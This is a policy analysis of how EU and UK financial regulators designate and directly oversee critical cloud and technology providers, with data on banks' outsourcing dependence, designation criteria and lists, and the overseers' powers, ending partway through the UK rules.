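# Direct oversight of cloud providers as critical third parties in finance, and whether it would suit the hosts of frontier AI

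## Cloud computing in finance and why supervising only the customer falls short

Under direct oversight of critical third parties, financial regulators oversee a bank's technology supplier themselves instead of leaving that to the bank. Europe has two laws that provide for this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created a regime that took in its first companies in July 2026. Both laws can cover other suppliers, but much of the concern behind them is about cloud providers, which rent out computing, storage and software run in their own data centres. The largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Regulators want cloud providers to have operational resilience, which is the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to a service.

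Direct oversight may also be useful outside finance. Developers of frontier AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rely heavily on other companies' data centres, so a developer and its host each control part of the defences around a model. Banks and their cloud providers divide control in a similar way, and financial regulators have spent years working out how to deal with this.

### What banks buy, and from how few

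A bank that moves to the cloud rents some of its computers instead of owning them. It can rent only processing power and storage and install its own programs (infrastructure as a service). For a higher fee, the provider also runs the operating systems and databases (platform as a service). Or the bank can rent a finished program, say for email or customer records, and only enter its data and decide who may log in (software as a service). In a public cloud, the provider serves many unrelated customers from the same pool of machines. Public cloud and software as a service are the most common choices among the euro area's large banks, according to *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025), a set of slides from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises those banks directly.

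The ECB (2025) acknowledged in its guide to cloud outsourcing that cloud services cost less than in-house systems, grow with demand, and come with up-to-date security, backups and disaster recovery. A provider's security staff are probably better than any a mid-sized bank could hire. The case for oversight rests on the risk of outages hitting many banks at once, and it holds even if the cloud makes each bank safer. Fifty banks that share a provider may have fewer outages in total than if each ran its own data centre, but they would have them all at the same time rather than on different days.

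Cloud services grew from around 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, according to *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (Tuominen, 2026). Since 2022, the ECB has collected a register of outsourcing contracts from every large euro-area bank each year (ECB, *Outsourcing register*, 2024). The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) analysed the registers for the end of 2023. Nearly all the banks had cloud contracts for critical functions, and average cloud spending per bank had risen from €50.2 million to about €57 million in a year. Half of what the banks spent on critical services from outside suppliers went to 30 companies. The table gives other figures from the same analysis and its slides.

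| Critical services that large euro-area banks buy from outside suppliers | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of contracts per bank | 98 | 101 |
| Share of spending on contracts that banks rate difficult or impossible to move to another supplier | 80% | 82% |
| Share of technology contracts with suppliers outside the EU | 22% | 27% |

Banks would also find 95% of the hard-to-move contracts difficult or impossible to take back in-house. They marked most of the 82% as "difficult"; they marked only about 9% as "impossible".

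These numbers cover outsourcing of every kind. Technology made up 47% of the spending, ahead of payment services, cash management and other categories. The ratings are the banks' own, and the numbers don't show how many banks rely on the same provider for the same function, which matters most for a common failure. A supplier could enter the top 30 through a single very large contract with one bank.

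The public evidence on finance's dependence on cloud providers comes mostly from supervisors, who see more than they publish. In a November 2025 speech, the ECB (2025) described banks as dependent on a handful of cloud companies that, for some functions, they could hardly replace. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that the same providers serve thousands of firms. British data should improve after March 2027, when firms must start filing yearly registers of their material suppliers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026).

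### Who secures what

Cloud contracts follow a principle called shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the underlying infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. Nathaly Rey, a director at Google Cloud, wrote in the same magazine as Tuominen that this model is critical to how the cloud operates, and cited it as an example of how providers differ from the financial firms regulators are used to.

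When a bank runs its payments program on rented machines, the provider looks after the buildings, the power, the hardware and the software that keeps each customer's data separate. The bank updates its own programs, encrypts its files and decides which employees may log in. A break-in using a clerk's stolen password is therefore the bank's failure, but a flaw in the separating software that lets one customer read another's data is the provider's, and the bank could not have prevented it however careful it was. The division of responsibility depends on the service. A bank that rents finished software has much less to secure, though it still controls the passwords and settings.

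Responsibility for outages is divided in the same way, though less neatly. The bank decides whether to pay for a second copy of its system in a distant data centre, but the provider controls how independent the two centres are. If both rely on one login service and that service goes down, the second copy fails along with the first.

### Reaching the provider through its customer

Until recently, regulators could oversee the provider's share of responsibility only through the bank. This indirect oversight is based on the rule that a bank may outsource a task but remains answerable for it. In the EU, the main text was the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing.

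Before signing a contract, the bank carries out due diligence on the provider's finances and security, where the data will sit, and which subcontractors will handle it. The contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to audit the provider and inspect its premises and records. The bank also needs an exit plan for moving the service elsewhere without interrupting its business. The supervisor checks that the bank has done all this. If the provider falls short, the supervisor can press the bank to renegotiate, arrange a backup or, as a last resort, leave.

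Supervisors still use this approach. The ECB (2025) addressed its July 2025 cloud guide to banks. It said it issued the guide because banks must understand, assess and monitor the technology they rent, and because it had found deficiencies in their outsourcing. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025) records that AWS nevertheless commented on the draft, which suggests that pressure on customers reaches the supplier.

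Banks have not always done their part. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Outsourcing and its risks are a top priority* (2024) that more than 10% of banks' outsourcing contracts for critical functions broke the rules. The ECB put the share at 9.9% in the next year's data, an improvement of two percentage points. In February 2024 the ECB took the lapses as a sign that the banks concerned were not thinking hard enough about outsourcing risk. Two years later Tuominen still found some banks behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for disruption. In the same magazine, Santa Purgaile, deputy governor of the Bank of Latvia, described how firms outside banking had struggled even to compile registers and map their technology dependencies.

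Some of this is neglect by customers. Direct oversight of providers would not address that neglect, which is a reason to keep the older rules in force. The argument for adding direct oversight is that customers cannot do some things even when they try.

### What a diligent customer still cannot do

A single bank lacks bargaining power with a hyperscaler, which sells a standard service to many buyers. The service is cheap largely because it is standard, and a bank that asks for a different design is asking the provider to change the product for everybody. The bank could threaten to leave, but banks themselves rate most of their critical outside contracts as hard to move.

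Indirect rules can fix part of this problem. When the law obliges every bank to obtain an audit clause, a provider that refuses the clause risks losing the whole sector, so each bank gains the leverage it would have if the banks negotiated together. DORA does this by listing terms that contracts must contain. The approach works best for terms that a lawyer can write in advance, such as a right to inspect the login service. A duty to rebuild that service so that it cannot take down two data centres together is much harder to put into 50 separate contracts, and no single bank would know to ask for it.

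That last difficulty arises because a bank can see only part of its provider's business. An audit covers the controls around the bank's own service, but not the provider's other customers, whose affairs the provider has good reason to keep private, and it may reveal little about the shared systems underneath. A bank can therefore draw up a sound exit plan without learning that its clearing house depends on the same data centre, or that forty competitors plan to move to the same alternative. Subcontracting makes this worse, and the ECB counted an average of four subcontractors per contract. Banks can pool their audits or rely on an independent auditor's certificate, which saves everyone money, but a certificate covers only what the auditor set out to examine.

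A regulator can see some of the overlaps without any power over the provider by comparing all the customers' registers. EU authorities did this when they chose which providers to oversee. Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* describes how they gathered registers from financial firms across the EU in April and May 2025. The registers show who depends on whom, but somebody has to look inside the provider to find out whether two data centres share a weakness.

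When a bank decides how much to spend on protection, it counts its own losses. It has no commercial reason to count the harm to others, such as payments that fail to reach other banks, shops whose card terminals stop, or depositors elsewhere who start to worry. Peter Storgaard, head of financial stability at Denmark's central bank, argued in the same magazine as Tuominen that companies naturally look to their own operations, so someone else must plan for the functions that society needs. The central bank had found that Danish finance, though mature, needed further measures to keep basic payments and customer data available during a long failure of a central system. It recommended a shared vault for deposit data and emergency platforms that no single bank had reason to build.

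This problem would remain if every bank could see everything and bargain hard.

### Fifty banks and one fix

A small example shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose 50 banks use one provider, and each loses 1 if it fails. For simplicity, assume the provider is certain to fail unless it makes a fix that costs it 10. Its contracts cap the compensation it owes at 2 in total, or 0.04 per bank.

| Who considers paying for the fix | Cost | Loss avoided | Net result |
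|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 banks and the provider, taken together | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| The provider alone | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| One bank alone | 10 | 0.96 | −9.04 |

The fix is worth its cost to the group as a whole, but not to any single member. This problem remains when the failure is uncertain. If the failure has probability *p*, the fix is worth having whenever 50 × *p* exceeds 10, which means whenever *p* is above one in five. The provider would pay only if 2 × *p* exceeded 10, which is impossible because *p* cannot be greater than 1.

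If 50 banks split the bill, the fix would cost each of them 0.2 and save each 0.96. Even 11 banks could cover the full cost of 10 and come out slightly ahead, since together they would save 11 × 0.96, or 10.56. But a repair to a shared system protects every customer, including those that paid nothing, so each bank does best if others pay. The banks would also have to learn that the fix exists, agree on its price and check that the provider had made it.

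Supervisors who have authority only over the banks could also require each one to buy a backup. If a backup costs 0.5, the banks would want one anyway, but together they would spend 25 to avoid a loss that could have been prevented at the source for 10. If a backup costs 1.5, no bank would buy one voluntarily, and requiring them would force the banks to spend 75 to prevent a loss of 50.

So far the example includes only losses to the banks and the provider. Suppose each bank's outage also costs its depositors, trading partners and local shops 1 in total. The full harm is now 100, so a fix costing 60 would be worth making. Fifty banks acting together would still turn it down, because they would save only 48.

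The weakest assumption is that the provider would lose only the compensation it pays, because a serious outage would also damage its reputation and future sales. If those losses exceeded 8, it would make the fix unprompted, and hyperscalers do have strong commercial reasons to stay online. The size of those losses depends largely on whether customers would leave after a failure, and banks' own ratings of how hard it is to switch suggest that many would not, at least not quickly. A higher liability cap could also make the fix worthwhile for the provider, but it would have to exceed 10 if failure were certain and 40 if the chance of failure were one in four.

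A regulator with power over the provider could take into account all 50 losses and the wider harm, and require the fix. It would need to know roughly what the fix costs and how likely the failure is. The example gives both numbers, but in practice the provider knows them best, and a regulator that guessed badly could order an expensive fix for an unlikely failure. The power to obtain information therefore matters about as much as the power to give instructions.

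### From guidance to legislation

The EU moved first. In April 2019 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, advised the European Commission to consider a legal framework for overseeing critical providers. The Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, and Parliament and Council adopted it in December 2022. The act kept indirect oversight and made it uniform. It turned much of the existing guidance on technology suppliers into binding law for almost the whole financial sector and set common rules for reporting incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents reported under those rules in the first year. The act also added direct oversight of the most important technology suppliers. The authorities named 19 of them in November 2025, and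 according to Tuominen the oversight framework has been fully operational since January 2026.

Britain had left the EU by then and took its own route. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that dependence on a few suppliers would probably require further measures, some of them needing legislation. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA new powers over critical third parties. They published their final rules in November 2024, and these took effect on 1 January 2025, but the rules bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. In January 2026, as Morrison Foerster recount, a parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate the major cloud and AI providers before the end of the year. The first four designations, all of cloud and technology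 companies, came that July, eighteen months after the rules took effect.

Banks keep their duties under both systems. The FCA described the British regime as a complement to the outsourcing rules, with firms still answerable for due diligence and contingency plans. Supervisors also do not regard the underlying problem as solved. In autumn 2026, the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) still listed external dependencies among the EU financial system's key vulnerabilities.

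Competition law addresses the providers' market power separately. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced inquiries into whether AWS and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant digital platforms. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) took the preliminary view that they should. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the final decision was due in November but could slip, and by early December there was no sign that the Commission had made it. Gatekeeper status would require both companies to let customers move their data out, which would strengthen a bank's negotiating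 position but give it no more insight into the provider's shared systems.

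## When a provider counts as critical

Financial regulators can inspect a provider's shared systems only after designation, the formal decision that brings a named company under direct oversight. Both the EU and the UK reserve designation for "critical" providers, but they define the word differently. In the EU, a provider must pass a set of numerical tests before anyone exercises judgement. In the UK, the Treasury forms an opinion after considering two factors set out in law, with no numerical tests.

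### The EU's criteria

DORA covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). A designated supplier is a critical ICT third-party provider, or CTPP. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) make the decision jointly, using four criteria from the European Union's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), the part of DORA on designation:

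- the effect on financial services if the provider suffered a large-scale failure, given how many financial firms it serves and how large they are;
- the importance of those firms to the financial system;
- how far firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions, whether directly or through a subcontractor;
- how hard the provider is to replace.

The ESAs must base a designation on all four criteria. A function is "critical or important" if its disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Each firm decides which of its functions meet this definition, so the same cloud service may be treated as supporting a critical function at one bank but not at another.

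*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turned these criteria into a two-stage assessment. The ESAs work mainly from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms file with national supervisors, but may also use any other information they hold.

The first stage combines six quantitative measures into four tests. The measures cover only services that support critical or important functions.

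| First-stage test | What the provider must reach |
|---|---|
| Spread | It serves at least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, and its customers hold at least 10% of that category's assets |
| Important banks | Its customers include one global systemically important bank, or three other systemically important banks, or one of those others with a score above 3,000 |
| Other important firms | Its customers include one systemic clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository, or three other systemic firms that are not banks |
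| Difficulty of replacement | For at least 10% of the firms in one category, either no alternative provider has the capacity or moving the service would be highly difficult |

A global systemically important bank is one whose failure could damage the world's financial system. "Other" systemically important banks matter to the EU or to a single country. Supervisors score this second group on a scale where the scores of all of a country's banks add up to 10,000, so a bank that scores above 3,000 makes up more than 30% of its national system.

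The 10% thresholds are fairly low, and a provider needs to reach them in only one category. The tests on important customers are stricter than they look, because a provider has to pass both. Read literally, the regulation excludes a company that serves every bank in Europe but no systemic exchange, clearing house or insurer. A hyperscaler would easily meet this condition, but a specialist in banking software might not.

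In the second stage, the ESAs assess the providers that passed the first, using criteria that have no thresholds. They consider how badly customers' operations would suffer if the service stopped, whether the important customers depend on one another, and whether the service is critical to what customers do. They also consider whether real alternatives exist and how far the provider depends on the same subcontractors for the services behind customers' critical functions.

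The second stage can only remove candidates. If the registers understate how much firms depend on a supplier, and the ESAs have no better data, the supplier is dropped without anyone assessing what would happen if it failed. The designers wanted a filter because financial firms buy a great many ICT services and the ESAs could not examine every supplier in depth, but the filter can miss unusual cases.

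### From assessment to designation in the EU

One of the three ESAs acts as Lead Overseer for each provider. To choose it, the ESAs add up the total assets of all the financial firms that use the provider. If banks hold the largest share, the European Banking Authority takes the lead, and if insurers do, the insurance authority does.

The Lead Overseer tells the provider the result of the assessment, and the provider has six weeks to reply with a reasoned statement. The Lead Overseer must consider the reply and may ask for more information. If the provider meets every first-stage test and the second stage also finds it critical, the ESAs must designate it. The provider can therefore dispute the facts, but it gains little by arguing that oversight would be burdensome. It is also at some disadvantage in disputing the facts, because it knows how many financial customers it has but may not know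 how they classified its services or rated the difficulty of leaving. Oversight starts within a month of the final notice, and the provider must tell its financial customers about the designation.

A company that is not on the list can apply to join it for a fixed fee, and the ESAs decide within six months. European Union (2025) rules for these applications require the company to supply details of its financial customers, a list of any existing CTPPs that rely on it, where available, and a self-assessment. It is unclear whether an applicant that misses a threshold could succeed. DORA's preamble offers the option to critical providers that the criteria do not capture automatically, which suggests that it could. But under Article 31 the application goes through the ordinary designation decision, and the European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), a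 non-binding guide to their oversight, describes the process as a re-assessment.

Four kinds of supplier are exempt:

- **Financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms.** Financial supervisors already oversee them, and should take the risk to their customers into account.
- **Suppliers under central-bank oversight.** The ESAs' guide gives as examples SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, the securities depository Euroclear, and TARGET2, a payment system run by the euro area's central banks.
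- **Companies that supply technology within their own corporate group.** Supervisors already monitor risks at group level.
- **Suppliers that work in only one member state, for financial firms active only there.** The legislators considered their activities limited and saw no cross-border impact.

### The UK's test

In the UK, section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Treasury designate as a critical third party (CTP) anyone who provides services to at least one regulated financial firm or piece of market infrastructure. Market infrastructure includes clearing houses, exchanges, securities depositories and recognised payment systems. The services do not have to involve technology, so a company that moved banknotes could in principle qualify.

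The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure or disruption of the services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It can consider several services together, even if none of them would pose that threat alone. Including confidence widens the test, since an outage that cost little money could still frighten depositors.

When it forms its opinion, the Treasury must consider two factors. The first is how material the provider's services are to activities that are essential to the UK economy, or to the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It does not matter who carries out those activities or where, so the Treasury can count harm to shops and households as well as to banks. The second factor is the number and type of the provider's financial customers. Section 312L does not mention how easily customers could replace the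 provider, but it does not prevent the Treasury from considering this.

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA usually start the process by recommending a company to the Treasury, though the Treasury can also act without a recommendation. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the next steps. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the company, which usually has three months to make its case. Meanwhile, the Treasury consults the regulators and, where useful, other government departments. It expects to decide within three months after that period ends, so a case should take about six months in all.

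The Treasury then designates the company by regulations, a form of secondary legislation. These are public, but Parliament does not debate or approve them. The regulators review the list regularly and can recommend that the Treasury remove a company, by a similar and possibly quicker process. When the first designations came out, the FCA noted that designation differs from authorisation, the licence a bank needs to operate. A cloud provider does not need the regulators' permission to trade, and designation does not certify the quality of its services.

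A company has more grounds to dispute being designated critical under the EU's rules, because it can challenge a percentage. Under the UK's rules, it would have to persuade the Treasury, or eventually a court, that an opinion about a possible threat was wrong. But this discretion lets the UK respond to a dependence that nobody foresaw when writing the law.

### Designating a company, overseeing some of its services

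The Treasury designates a legal entity, but the regulators oversee only its systemic third-party services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. In its decision letter, the Treasury tells the company which of its services are material at the time, and the regulators can revise that judgement later. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* describes this limit as a way to keep oversight proportionate.

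The limit matters most for companies that do many things. BlackRock is best known for managing investments, but it also sells other institutions a technology platform called Aladdin. When the Treasury designated a BlackRock company in November 2026, it said that oversight of the new CTPs would cover specific systemic services, such as certain technology platforms, and not the rest of their operations (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The CTP regime would therefore not cover the performance of BlackRock's funds. The same principle applies to a hyperscaler, which may sell banks both the computers that run their payments and a tool for scheduling meetings.

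The EU draws a wider boundary. According to the ESAs' guide, oversight under DORA can in principle extend to any ICT service that a CTPP sells to financial firms, but not to non-ICT services or to problems that affect only customers outside finance. The ESAs use a yearly risk assessment to decide what to examine first, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### The companies on the two lists

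The European Supervisory Authorities published their first *List of designated CTPPs*, with 19 entries, on 18 November 2025. DORA requires a yearly update, but no 2026 list had appeared by early December 2026. The first list is based largely on the registers from spring 2025, so it cannot reflect suppliers that financial firms have started using since then, which may include AI developers.

The first UK designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered four companies. On 17 November the Treasury announced five more, bringing the total to nine. The law sets no maximum, but the Treasury expects the number to stay small. The table sorts both lists roughly by type of business, though several companies would fit in more than one row.

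| Main business | EU list | UK list |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, software and computing | Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl; Google Cloud EMEA Limited; Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited; Oracle Nederland B.V.; International Business Machines Corporation (IBM); SAP SE | The same Amazon, Google and Microsoft companies as on the EU list; Oracle Corporation UK Limited |
| Data centres | Equinix (EMEA) B.V.; InterXion HeadQuarters B.V. | None |
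| Telecommunications | Colt Technology Services; Deutsche Telekom AG; Orange SA | None |
| Consulting and managed IT | Accenture plc; Capgemini SE; Kyndryl Inc.; NTT DATA Inc.; Tata Consultancy Services Limited | None |
| Financial data, software and payments | Bloomberg L.P.; Fidelity National Information Services, Inc.; LSEG Data and Risk Limited | BlackRock Financial Management, Inc.; Bloomberg L.P.; Bottomline Technologies Limited; Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited; Form3 UK Limited |

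Five corporate groups appear on both lists: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. The two sides chose different legal entities only for Oracle. The companies have an interest in the two regimes being compatible, and Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, told Wraight's outlet that "a coherent global approach will be key."

The EU assesses a corporate group as a whole, and according to the ESAs' guide, they designate the parent company where applicable. The entries for SAP and Orange are consistent with this. For the hyperscalers, however, they listed European subsidiaries, which affects how far the ESAs' powers reach abroad.

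The EU list extends well beyond cloud providers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that it includes managed-service companies and financial technology specialists, and that some absent companies could arguably have met the criteria. The UK began with cloud providers and then added specialists in financial technology. The Treasury is working in rounds and may yet designate data-centre and telecommunications companies, so their absence in 2026 is weak evidence that the UK does not consider them critical.

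### A large provider that customers could easily replace

Suppose that 60% of the EU's banks use the same security program for critical functions, and that several rivals sell a good substitute. The program would pass the first-stage test on spread. It would pass the replacement test if the firms that would find it highly difficult to move made up 10% of all firms in a category, counting those that have never bought the program. To reach that threshold among banks, one in six of the banks using the program would have to report great difficulty, because 10% is a sixth of 60%. If only 12% of banks used it, five in six of them would have to do so.

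A provider with a large market share is likely to fail the replacement test for critical status only if nearly all its customers could leave without much trouble. Judging by the ratings that large euro-area banks gave their critical contracts, few large providers are in that position. But a bank might be reluctant to report that it would struggle to leave a provider, because its supervisor could then ask about its exit plan.

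Individual answers may also mislead if all the firms have to switch providers at once. Fifty banks could each truthfully report that a rival provider has room for them, even if it has room for only ten. The ESAs could account for this when they consider real alternatives in the second stage, but only if the provider reaches that stage.

Ease of replacement is also a poor guide to the harm an outage does in its first hours. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including at banks, brokers, exchanges and payment processors. A bank that could switch to another product within a month would still have faced serious disruption that day. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* pointed out that CrowdStrike was absent from the EU list. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, was also absent.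 On the day the ESAs published the list, Cloudflare had an outage lasting several hours that took down several online brokers and trading platforms.

The ESAs published names without giving reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which test these companies failed, if they failed one. Customers may have rated them as easy to replace, or may not have recorded their services as supporting critical functions. The UK has not designated either company, but its Treasury could do so without first showing that customers would struggle to switch providers.

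### A small provider on which every payment depends

Neither regime sets a minimum size for providers. A company with 20 employees could become a CTPP if enough banks used it and it met the other conditions. The EU's tests count customers, though, which is a problem when a whole market depends on a supplier through a single customer.

A small company might have only one client, the operator of a national payment system. If the company's software failed, every bank in the country would suffer, but none of them would have a contract with it. DORA's categories of financial firm do not include operators of payment systems, so the client would not count towards the share of firms in any category that use the company. A clearing house would count, but one customer in a category of 20 is only 5%. The company would fail the test on spread unless the ESAs also counted the banks that rely on it indirectly.

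Central banks oversee the most important payment systems in other ways, so the gap is smaller in practice. This also explains one absence that A-Team Insight noticed. The ESAs left out SWIFT, which is central to cross-border payments, because it is exempt. The same article mentions DTCC, which estimates that its trade repository processes about 80% of derivatives transactions worldwide. DTCC is probably missing because DORA treats trade repositories as financial firms, which are exempt.

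The UK's test covers this kind of supplier more directly. The supplier needs only one customer, which can be a recognised payment system or a company that the Treasury has specified as a service provider to such a system. The second round of UK designations included Form3, a payments technology company far smaller than any hyperscaler. Form3 runs its services on several cloud providers at once, so that payments can continue if one fails. The UK designated it anyway, presumably because spreading a service across clouds does not protect customers against a fault in the service itself.

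### A subcontractor with no bank among its customers

A bank may buy software from one company that rents machines from a second, which in turn rents space in a third company's data centre. DORA's third criterion covers this indirect reliance, and the Commission's regulation provides for the ESAs to assess subcontractors and, where applicable, designate them. A data-centre company with no customers in the financial sector could therefore become a CTPP.

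To designate a supplier with no direct financial customers, the ESAs would first have to identify it. They can count the banks that rely on a subcontractor only if it appears in registers or other sources. The ESAs designated two large data-centre operators, Equinix and InterXion, but both rent space to many kinds of business, probably including financial firms. Their designation therefore does not prove that the ESAs can identify a supplier that has no financial firms as direct customers.

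The voluntary route might help here, since an applicant has to list the CTPPs that rely on it, but a subcontractor has little obvious reason to volunteer for supervision it would have to pay for. Morgan Lewis suggested that the ESAs could instead scrutinise how designated companies manage their subcontractors.

UK law is less clear. Under section 312L, a company can be designated only if it provides services to at least one regulated firm or piece of market infrastructure, and unlike Article 31, the section does not mention subcontracting. The Treasury could argue that a data centre serves the bank whose programs run inside it, regardless of the contracts. A company resisting designation could argue that it serves only its direct customer.

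### A provider that works in one country

Suppose a software company runs the accounts of every savings bank in one EU country, and those banks operate only there. The company would be exempt from direct oversight, even though its failure could leave millions of people without access to their money. National supervisors would have to rely on their powers over the banks.

The exemption would no longer apply if the company sold its services in another member state or one of its client banks opened a branch abroad. The company would probably still escape designation, because the ESAs measure its shares against the whole EU. A supplier could serve every bank in a small country without coming near 10% of Europe's banks or their assets. The EU regime is meant to deal with suppliers that matter across the Union, so it leaves smaller countries without direct oversight of some companies they could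 hardly do without.

The UK considers the risk to its own financial system, so a purely domestic supplier can qualify as critical. If Form3 or Bottomline did the same work for the same number of banks in only one mid-sized EU country, the ESAs could not designate it.

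## What the overseers can examine and what providers must do

Once a provider is designated, the EU's overseers examine it and recommend improvements. The UK's regulators have written binding rules, and a designated provider must show them that it complies. Five corporate groups, including the three hyperscalers, are subject to both regimes.

### Who oversees a provider in the EU

Under DORA (EUR-Lex), the Lead Overseer is the provider's main point of contact. It must judge whether the provider has "comprehensive, sound and effective" arrangements for managing the technology risks it may pose to financial firms, and it adopts the formal decisions and recommendations. But the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) have pooled their staff under one director for the daily work. According to the ESAs' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), this joint oversight venture has been running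 since October 2024, about a year before the first designations.

Each provider has its own joint examination team of specialists in technology and operational risk. They come from the ESAs and from the national authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers. The authorities that enforce NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, can also send staff, as can one national authority from the country where the provider is established.

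The Oversight Forum gives national authorities a part in the decisions. Its members are the chairs of the three ESAs and a senior official from each member state, with observers from the Commission, the ECB, the EU's cybersecurity agency and other bodies. The Lead Overseer must consult the Forum before using its powers. The Forum can also assess the findings on all the providers together each year, which could reveal weaknesses that several of them share. A smaller committee, the Joint Oversight Network, coordinates the three Lead Overseers.

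This consultation probably slows decisions, but it is useful because national supervisors hear from banks about trouble with a provider and must decide what the banks should do if the provider rejects a recommendation. The provider also benefits because it is less likely to face conflicting demands. Once the Lead Overseer has adopted its yearly plan for a provider, national financial authorities can take measures concerning that provider only with the Lead Overseer's agreement.

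### A year of oversight under DORA

The yearly cycle starts with a risk assessment of each provider. The overseers look at what it sells to financial firms, what could go wrong and which controls it has in place. They draw on incident notifications, the findings of bank supervisors and the results of earlier examinations. The assessment determines how closely they examine the provider and what goes into the provider's individual plan for the year. The overseers also keep a three-year plan that covers all the providers.

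The provider receives a draft of its plan and has 15 calendar days to submit a statement about the effects on customers outside the financial sector, and it can suggest ways to reduce any risk to them. Banks share a hyperscaler's systems with hospitals and shops, so a change that helps the banks could cause problems for the other customers.

The overseers can examine almost anything that affects the security or reliability of the provider's services to financial firms. Article 33 of DORA covers physical security, risk management, recovery plans, governance, testing and audits. It also covers how the provider handles incidents, which technical standards it uses, and how easily customers can move their data and programs elsewhere. The assessment focuses on services that support critical or important functions, but must extend to other services where necessary to address all the relevant risks.

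The overseers have several ways to collect information, some much more intrusive than others.

| Method | What the overseers can do | Whether the provider must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Regular monitoring | Hold meetings and collect documents such as organisation charts, technology budgets, security test reports and audited accounts | It has a general duty to cooperate in good faith |
| Simple request | Ask for specified information by a set date | No, but any answer must be accurate |
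| Request by decision | Demand specified information by a set date | Yes, though it can appeal |
| General investigation | Examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic | Yes, once the Lead Overseer issues a decision |
| Inspection | Enter business premises, seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires, and examine systems, networks, devices and data | Yes within the EU, once the Lead Overseer issues a decision |

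The overseers may open an investigation without suspecting a problem, simply to understand a provider's business and its most critical services. They can also investigate one risk across several providers, look closely at a particular concern, or check whether a provider has carried out earlier recommendations. No bank could organise the comparison across providers, since a bank has no right to inspect companies it does not use.

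Inspections also cover more than a bank's own audit. They include every relevant system that contributes to services for financial firms, even a login service that all the provider's customers share. The overseers normally give reasonable notice, but they can arrive unannounced in an emergency or if a warning would defeat the purpose. Afterwards they send the provider their report to check for factual errors, and they hold a closing meeting with it to discuss the main findings and possible deadlines.

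The overseers may also consider certificates and audit reports that the provider supplies. This saves work, but relying on these documents too heavily brings back a weakness of indirect oversight.

### What the Lead Overseer can recommend

Within three months of completing an investigation or inspection, the Lead Overseer adopts its recommendations, each of which addresses a specific finding. They can concern any of the areas it assesses. Article 35 mentions these in particular:

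- security and quality requirements, including how the provider rolls out patches, updates and encryption;
- the terms on which it serves financial firms, including their technical implementation, where a change would prevent single points of failure or limit the damage from one;
- planned subcontracting that may put financial firms' services or financial stability at risk;
- a request not to enter into a further subcontract at all, if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work concerns a critical or important function, and the risk is clear and serious.

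Under the item on single points of failure, the Lead Overseer could recommend redesigning a login service on which two data centres both depend.

Suppose inspectors find this fault and finish their work on 1 March. The Lead Overseer has until 1 June to adopt a recommendation. It must first give the provider 30 days to describe the effect on customers outside finance, so it has to send the draft by 2 May. If the Lead Overseer issues the recommendation on 1 June, the provider has 60 days, until 31 July, to say that it intends to follow the recommendation or explain why it will not.

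The ESAs' guide gives example deadlines of three to six months for short-term repairs and up to one or two years for complex ones. If the two years ran from 1 June, the provider could finish redesigning its login service 27 months after the inspection without missing a deadline. Until then, it would have to give the overseers a repair plan and, on request, progress reports, and the banks would still have to manage the risk.

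### The rules that bind UK providers

In the UK, a CTP has duties from the day it is designated, before any regulator has examined it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA can each make rules for CTPs, and the law requires them to coordinate. They published the final rules with a joint policy statement, the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), which the FCA numbered PS24/16. Each regulator issued its own legal text, but the duties are the same.

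The version issued by the Bank of England (2024) begins with six fundamental rules. A CTP must:

1. conduct its business with integrity;
2. act with due skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. have effective strategies and systems for managing risk;
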